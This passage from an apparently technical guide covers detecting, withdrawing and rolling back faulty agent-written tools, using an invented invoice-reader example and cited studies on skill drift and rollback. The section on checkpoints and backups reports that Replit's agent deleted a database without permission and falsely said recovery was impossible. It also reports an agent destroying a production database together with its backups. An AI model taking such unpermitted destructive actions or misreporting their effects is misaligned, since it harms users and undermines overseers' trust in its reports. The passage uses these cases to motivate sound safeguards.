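Updating a model can also change how much a tool helps. In *Before the Next Rollout*, Wang, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured a skill's usefulness as the success rate with the skill minus the success rate with a control that lacked its specific guidance. They trained a small model further and left the skills unchanged. Across six benchmarks, the share of evaluated skills that became less useful ranged from 32 to 54.5 percent. A measurement made before an update may therefore no longer hold afterwards. These figures don't show that updates generally make skills less useful, because about half would have declined if usefulness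 had moved up or down at random.

The skills were written guidance, and a skill can become less useful without getting worse. Suppose an old model reads 60 percent of invoices correctly on its own and a new model reads 93 percent, but both reach 95 percent with the tool. The tool's benefit has fallen from 35 percentage points to 2, though it is as accurate as before. The firm might keep the tool because it is cheaper or more consistent, but should repeat the calculation it used when deciding to accept it.

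Wang, Gai and colleagues also found a way to predict which skills to re-check first, by comparing the model's word choices before and after the update, with and without each skill. The method requires the model's internal probabilities and training data, which a firm using a hosted model won't normally have. That firm can instead run a few dozen saved tasks with and without the tool.

### Three warning signals

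Kaliyev and Maryanskyy propose three signals for monitoring a library, each for a different way it can get worse. The examples below are invented.

Silent rot is a monitoring signal in which a reused tool's score on held-out tests falls while task success holds steady. Suppose 97 percent of payment tasks succeed both before and after an update to the PDF library, but the invoice reader's held-out score drops from 300 out of 300 to 294. The task check only confirms that a payment file exists, so it misses the wrong totals. At 400 invoices a month, the firm can expect about eight wrong totals a month, costing $1,600 in all. This signal misses any fault that the held-out cases don't cover, and it becomes less informative as the cases age.

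The second signal, the reuse trap, appears when agents use a tool more often but a smaller share of those uses coincide with a successful task. In September, agents use the invoice reader in 200 tasks and 190 succeed. In October, they use it in 400 and 340 succeed. The success rate falls from 95 to 85 percent and failures rise from 10 to 60, although a count of successful uses alone would show a large improvement. The tool may be faulty, or agents may have started giving it credit notes. The tasks may also have become harder, in which case the signal flags a sound tool. The signal misses wrong results in tasks that still pass.

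A regression delta is an old task that fails after the library has changed, although the same capability worked before. Suppose all 60 saved invoice tasks passed when the firm promoted its invoice reader, but only 58 pass after agents have added 30 more tools. In both failures, the agent chose a new "document reader" whose description also mentions invoices. The invoice reader's own tests would never reveal this. However, saved tasks can't reveal problems with work they don't include, such as invoices from outside Europe.

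### Setting an alarm threshold

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy suggest blocking a release if its held-out score or its rate of correct reuse falls below that of the previous release. This rule suits ordinary code tested on a fixed set of cases, but it would produce frequent false alarms if applied to success rates in daily work, which vary by chance.

Suppose the firm has 50 trusted tools, agents use each tool in 100 tasks a month, and 5 percent of these tasks normally fail. The table shows three possible thresholds.

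| Failures in a month that raise an alarm | False alarms per year, all 50 tools | Chance of an alarm in one month if failures rise to 10% | The same, if they rise to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | About 230 | 94% | Over 99% |
| 10 or more | About 17 | 55% | 94% |
| 13 or more | About 1 | 20% | 75% |

People would soon ignore 230 false alarms a year, but the strictest threshold would often take months to detect a doubling of failures, so two thresholds work better than one. At ten failures, the firm could automatically run the held-out tests and check recent inputs, which takes little effort. At 13, it could quarantine the tool. A tool that sends payments should have lower thresholds. For a tool with only five calls a month, a success rate means very little, so the firm should check every result.

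Saved agent tasks can also fail by chance, like the protected questions in FinSkillOps. If each of 60 tasks does so 2 percent of the time, about 70 percent of runs will raise a false alarm. Repeating each failed task once, and raising an alarm only if it fails again, reduces that share to about 2 percent. But a real fault that makes a task fail half the time would then raise an alarm in only a quarter of runs, so the firm should also count the failures that disappear on the second attempt.

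## Withdrawing a faulty tool and undoing its effects

Withdrawing a tool means dealing with both the faulty code and what it has already done. Suppose the invented firm has promoted version 4 of its invoice reader, which an agent wrote to handle scanned invoices, and it brings back the comma fault. Nobody notices for 1,000 calls, until a supplier asks why it received 98,000 euros for an invoice of 980. By then the tool has returned 50 wrong totals, which cost the firm an average of $200 each, or $10,000 in all.

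The firm then works through six steps:

1. **Stop new calls.** Move version 4 to quarantine, so that the loading program refuses to run it, and hold any payments that haven't gone out.
2. **Restore the last good version.** This is version 3, if it reads the supplier's invoice correctly.
3. **Find the tools that depend on the faulty one.** The payment scheduler and the cash forecast both use its totals.
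4. **Find the results it produced.** The call log lists the 1,000 invoices that version 4 read.
5. **Repair or recompute those results.** Correct the accounts, settle the wrong payments and run the forecast again.
6. **Add a test that would have caught the fault.**

The first two steps take minutes and prevent further wrong totals, but the rest may take days. If anyone doubts version 3, clerks can enter the totals until somebody has checked that version.

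Quarantine may not stop every call, because an agent that loaded version 4 earlier may still be running it. Jarmak addresses a similar problem by requiring the system that receives a worker's changes to reject them once a team has replaced that worker, even if the old worker is still running. The payment scheduler could likewise refuse any total that comes with version 4's hash. The firm should also search for copies of the faulty number conversion, since agents often rewrite functions they could have called.

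### Restoring the last good version

In auto_research, each tool is a single commit, so Zhou can revert a tool in one operation. In version control, reverting adds a new commit that undoes the old one, so the faulty version stays in the history for the investigators. If the agent had put version 4 in the same commit as an improvement to the bank-statement reader, reverting that commit would remove both, and someone would have to separate them by hand while payments were on hold.

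The previous version may have the same fault, so the firm should run the invoice that exposed the fault through older versions until one reads the invoice correctly. If there are many versions, the firm can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. This finds the first faulty version among 64 in six tests, and shows how far back to look for wrong totals. If every version has the fault, there is no working version to restore and the clerks have to take over.

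A version that used to work well may also no longer suit current conditions. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) make this point about trained robot skills in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, because a robot's surroundings may have changed since training. Version 3 of the invoice reader could have the same problem if it needs an older PDF library or if a supplier has since changed its layout. The firm should therefore restore the lockfile along with the code and run the current tests before trusting version 3 again. Qin and colleagues also found that their program restored old skills without resetting the scores it used to judge later versions. The firm would similarly need to reset any alarm thresholds it had calculated from version 4's results.

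Changes that agents made to other tools because of the fault are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent noticed that the payment scheduler was receiving totals such as 1.24 for invoices of 1,240.50, and added a rule to the scheduler that multiplies any total below 10 by 1,000. The rule roughly corrects those payments while version 4 of the invoice reader is in use. After the firm restores version 3, the same rule makes the scheduler pay 8,500 euros on an invoice for 8.50. Restoring version 3 takes one operation, but only a test of the whole chain would reveal the new error.

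Agents often change several tools at once. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes a system that writes programs for Minecraft, as Voyager did, and repairs them when a task fails. With GPT-5-mini, 116 of 204 repair rounds (57 percent) changed more than one program. In one, a program for collecting iron and fuel had assumed that the fuel program it called always succeeded. The repair made the caller check how much fuel it had, and also changed the fuel program. Reverting only one of these changes would produce a combination that nobody had tested. If each tool has its own commit, such a repair takes two commits, and each message should name the other commit.

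### Code, data and payments

How far the firm can undo an effect depends on where the effect took place.

| Effect | Invented example | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and configuration | Version 4, and a setting that sends scanned invoices to it | Revert the commit | Workarounds in other tools |
| Files and databases | Wrong totals in the accounts, or a deleted table | Correct the entries or restore a snapshot | Gaps where entries were newer than the snapshot |
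| Payments and messages | 98,000 euros paid on an invoice for 980, and an email confirming it | Ask for the money back and send a correction | Money that the supplier doesn't return |

A snapshot is a copy of files or a database at one moment. Restoring one is the best remedy if an agent deletes the accounts, but a poor one for 50 wrong totals, because going back to a snapshot from before version 4 would also erase ten weeks of correct entries. The firm should correct the wrong entries individually.

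Payments need compensation, meaning a new action that offsets the old one. The firm has to ask overpaid suppliers for refunds and pay underpaid suppliers the rest. Rerunning the payment scheduler on all 1,000 invoices to recompute the results would pay the 950 correct invoices twice, so the second run must produce totals without sending payments.

Each corrective payment should also have an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Otherwise, a lost connection could lead the firm to send the same correction twice. If a service doesn't support such keys, Jarmak suggests, among other options, marking the outcome as unknown and finding out what happened before trying again.

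Delaying an effect is often easier than compensating for it. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a cleaning company whose agent could overwrite good job records, which would affect payouts. A consultant, CJ Combs, added a second agent that puts new records in temporary storage, where an employee can undo a mistake. The invented firm could similarly hold each day's payments until the next morning. Avinash Rajeev of PwC recommends using a fixed script for critical changes such as database updates. The script can write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact reverse operation. Practitioners offer this advice without measurements of how well it works, but both methods are inexpensive.

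### Checkpoints and backups

Some coding agents come with checkpoints, saved states of a project that the user can restore. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the company SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a database without permission. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that checkpoints had reversed the deletion, although the agent had told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. According to the spokesperson, the agent had hallucinated this, and Replit has since made it search the company's documentation to give users more accurate information.

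The claim that the recovery worked comes from the vendor. Still, the incident is a good reason to trust an agent's reports of damage no more than its reports of success. Someone who believed the agent might have spent days rebuilding a database that was still available. The opposite error could be worse, since people may permit riskier actions if an agent wrongly tells them it can undo everything.

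Undo features for agents also differ in what they cover. Rubrik, a security company, released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that can reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code repositories. It relies on snapshots of environments that Rubrik's software already monitors, so it wouldn't restore a database that nobody had connected to that software. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi warns that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

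A team can find out what its agent's checkpoints cover by running a short drill on test data. The agent edits one file, creates another by running a command, changes a database entry and sends a message to an address the team owns. The team then restores the checkpoint and checks which changes were undone. It should also check whether the restore removed other people's work, and repeat the drill when the agent's software changes.

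Backups are useful only if the agent can't destroy them too. Jarmak reports a case from spring 2026 in which an agent deleted a company's production database in nine seconds. The company couldn't recover the backups because the same credentials gave access to both the database and the backup store. The account is self-reported and doesn't show how common such losses are, but any team can check whether its database credentials also give access to its backups.

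Jarmak's rule is that no credential available to the agent should be able to delete or rewrite backups, or shorten how long the system keeps them. The rule also covers indirect routes, such as a service that would give the agent an administrator's token. The agent can still have a read-only view of whether the last backup succeeded. To test the rule, the team tries to delete a test backup from the agent's account and checks that the system refuses. The team also has to restore a backup from the recovery account, because a refused deletion doesn't show that recovery works.

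### Finding and correcting the wrong totals

Suppose the invented firm's accounts contain 3,000 totals from all versions of the invoice reader. If nobody recorded which version read which invoice, clerks have to check all 3,000, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. With the provenance records, they need to check only the 1,000 that version 4 read, which takes about 33 hours.

The firm can save most of that time too if it kept the original invoices. Version 3 reads the 1,000 invoices again, and a program compares its totals with version 4's. A clerk then examines the 50 that differ, which takes less than two hours. Version 3 can't read scanned invoices. It returned errors on 11 of the 650 invoices in its trial, so clerks will probably have to read about 17 of the 1,000 themselves.

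Both versions could return the same wrong total. The firm can estimate this risk by having a clerk check a random sample of the matching totals. If the clerk checks 300 and all are correct, at most about 1 percent of the rest should be wrong, or fewer than ten invoices. Checking 300 totals takes ten hours, and the firm might choose a smaller sample because version 3 had already passed its own trial.

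The firm can then follow the links between outputs to find the payments and forecasts that used the 50 wrong totals. It has to recompute the current cash forecast, but old forecasts that nobody will use again need only a note. Decisions based on the wrong forecasts are harder to correct. If a total of 98,000 instead of 980 led the firm to take out a loan, correcting the forecast won't recover the interest paid.

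Finally, the firm turns the supplier's invoice into a regression test. It first runs the test on version 4 to confirm that version 4 fails, because a test that the faulty version passes would not have caught the fault. The firm also needs to work out why the original checks missed the fault. Perhaps the new invoices used to test version 4 were all scans in English number format. The repaired tool, version 5, then starts again as a candidate.

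### What earlier detection saves

If the firm had found the fault after 100 calls instead of 1,000, it would have had 5 wrong totals and lost $1,000, saving $9,000. The corrections would also have been easier, since a supplier is more likely to still have money it received last week than money it received ten weeks ago.

The firm can detect faults earlier by having a clerk check a random share *f* of the totals. With 5 percent of totals wrong, the average number of calls before a check exposes the fault is

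1 / (0.05 × *f*).

Checking one invoice in 50 exposes the fault after 1,000 calls on average, while checking one in five exposes it after 100. If each check costs $1, an invented figure, the higher rate costs $360 more over 2,000 calls. Finding the fault 900 calls sooner saves $9,000. If a newly accepted version has an 8.3 percent chance of such a fault, as in the earlier example, the expected saving is 8.3% × $9,000, or about $750, which is more than the extra checks cost. The firm can reduce the checks once a version has handled many calls without a detected fault.

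Automatically comparing each total with the supplier's previous invoices would take even less work. It would immediately flag a total of 98,000 or 1.24 from a supplier that normally bills about 1,000. But it would miss smaller errors, such as a total that leaves out the tax, so it can't replace the random sample.

### Checking beforehand compared with rolling back afterwards

Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, using a simulated robot with two arms that has to put a peg into a hole. The robot's skills were trained neural networks, which received further training in each of 13 rounds. In three of the rounds, the researchers damaged the new version by adding random noise to its parameters. They repeated this in four runs with different random starting points, which gave 12 damaged versions for each of three policies:

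- Every new version goes into use.
- A new version goes into use only if its average reward in 30 trial episodes is no more than 10 percent below that of the current version. (The reward is the simulator's score for progress on the task.)
- Every new version goes into use, but the system restores the previous one if the reward falls more than 15 percent below the median of the last three rounds.

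| Policy | Damaged versions caught | Average drop in reward | Mistaken interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 14.5% | – |
| Check beforehand | 12 of 12 | None | Rejected 22.5% of undamaged versions |
| Rollback afterwards | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | None |

The perfect score for the check beforehand is weak evidence that it works, because Qin and colleagues warn that they chose the amount of damage to exceed the 10 percent limit, which nearly guaranteed the result. The damaged versions lost between 16 and 36 percent of the reward. The three versions that the rollback missed all came from the same run, so the 12 cases amount to far fewer than 12 independent trials. The rollback also had a more lenient threshold than the check, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

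The drops varied widely from case to case, so the larger drop under rollback doesn't mean that rollback made matters worse. Rollback can't prevent the initial drop because it happens only after a bad version is in use. With or without rollback, performance usually recovered after about one round because further training repaired most of the damage. Ordinary code doesn't recover this way, so the comma fault remains until someone changes the tool.

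The check beforehand needed 60 extra trial episodes per round. It rejected none of the undamaged versions in two runs, but 40 and 50 percent in the other two. Some of the rejected versions may still have been worse than the current one, because ordinary training can also reduce performance.

Neither threshold would catch the comma fault in the invoice reader, which reduces its accuracy from 100 to 95 percent, a drop within both the 10 and the 15 percent limits. Qin and colleagues found the same weakness when they tried milder damage, which never triggered a rollback.

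Shi and colleagues use both approaches when their system reorganises its Minecraft programs, for example by merging duplicates. The system checked the code of each proposed change before applying it, and rejected 43 of 139. After applying each of the others, it looked at three recent tasks that used the affected programs, and reversed the change if the success rate had fallen by more than 20 percent. The system rolled back changes 4 times in 131 rounds with GPT-5-mini and 12 times in 180 with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a weaker model. Seven of these 16 rollbacks followed a drop in performance, and the others followed errors in the reorganisation itself.

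Shi and colleagues plausibly attribute the low rollback rates to the earlier checks, but three tasks are too few to reveal most harmful changes. If the comma fault affects 5 percent of invoices, it has only a 14 percent chance of appearing in at least one of three invoices. The rule can also reverse harmless changes, because one additional failure in three tasks exceeds the 20 percent limit. If each task had a 10 percent chance of failing anyway, a harmless change made after three successes would have a 27 percent chance of being reversed.

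Evidence from working software teams is less direct. Google's *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development* (2025), the annual report of its DORA research programme, is based on a survey of technology professionals. Greater AI use was associated with a larger improvement in team performance among respondents who used rollback more often, and in individual effectiveness among those who committed code frequently. But greater AI use was also associated with less stable software delivery, and the report states that reliance on rollback "does not directly reduce instability". Google suspects that rollback helps because AI produces larger batches of code, which are harder to review and sometimes need undoing quickly.

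These comparisons between survey respondents don't show that rollback caused the better performance. Respondents also rated their own effectiveness and their teams'. Since 61 percent said they never used AI in a mode where it works with little supervision, the findings mostly concern people using assistants. The findings are consistent with the view that rollback makes faults less harmful but not less frequent.

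### Does easy rollback justify weaker checks?

Checks that also reject good tools may not be worth the time if a team can restore the old version in a minute. This argument is fairly strong in a simulation like the one Qin and colleagues used, where a bad version does no lasting harm and the check rejected more than a fifth of the undamaged versions.

The answer for other tools depends on how much a fault costs before someone finds it. In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 new tools are faulty and a check stops 80 percent of those, or 24 tools. If the check costs $80 per tool, it costs $8,000 for all 100. It is therefore worth doing if the average fault would cost more than $8,000 / 24, or about $333. (This leaves out the few sound tools that the check rejects.)

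| Invented tool | Loss before someone finds a fault | Expected loss prevented per tool checked | Worth $80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws charts that a person always looks at | $20 | $5 | No |
| Reads invoices; fault found after 100 calls | $1,000 | $240 | Yes |
| Reads invoices; fault found after 1,000 calls | $10,000 | $2,400 | Yes |
| Sends payments; fault found after 1,000 calls | $100,000 | $24,000 | Yes |

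The speed of the rollback hardly matters here because most of the loss occurs before anyone knows a rollback is needed. Restoring version 3 in a minute instead of a day avoids about 20 calls to the faulty tool, which would produce one wrong total and lose the firm $200. Finding the fault after 100 calls instead of 1,000 saves 45 times as much.

Easy rollback therefore justifies weaker checks for tools like the chart maker, whose faults are obvious and have no lasting effects. It doesn't justify them when wrong results look normal, as those caused by the comma fault often do, when the effects extend beyond the firm's own systems, or when the tool can damage the backups, since the firm may then have nothing to restore.

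A team can also limit the damage by giving a new version only part of the work at first, a common practice in software releases called a canary deployment. If version 4 had read a tenth of the invoices and the firm had checked its results after a month, the firm would have found about two wrong totals and lost $400, compared with $4,000 if version 4 had read them all. But evidence accumulates ten times more slowly this way, so collecting 650 clean results would take more than 16 months. A trial alongside the existing method is therefore better for the invoice reader.
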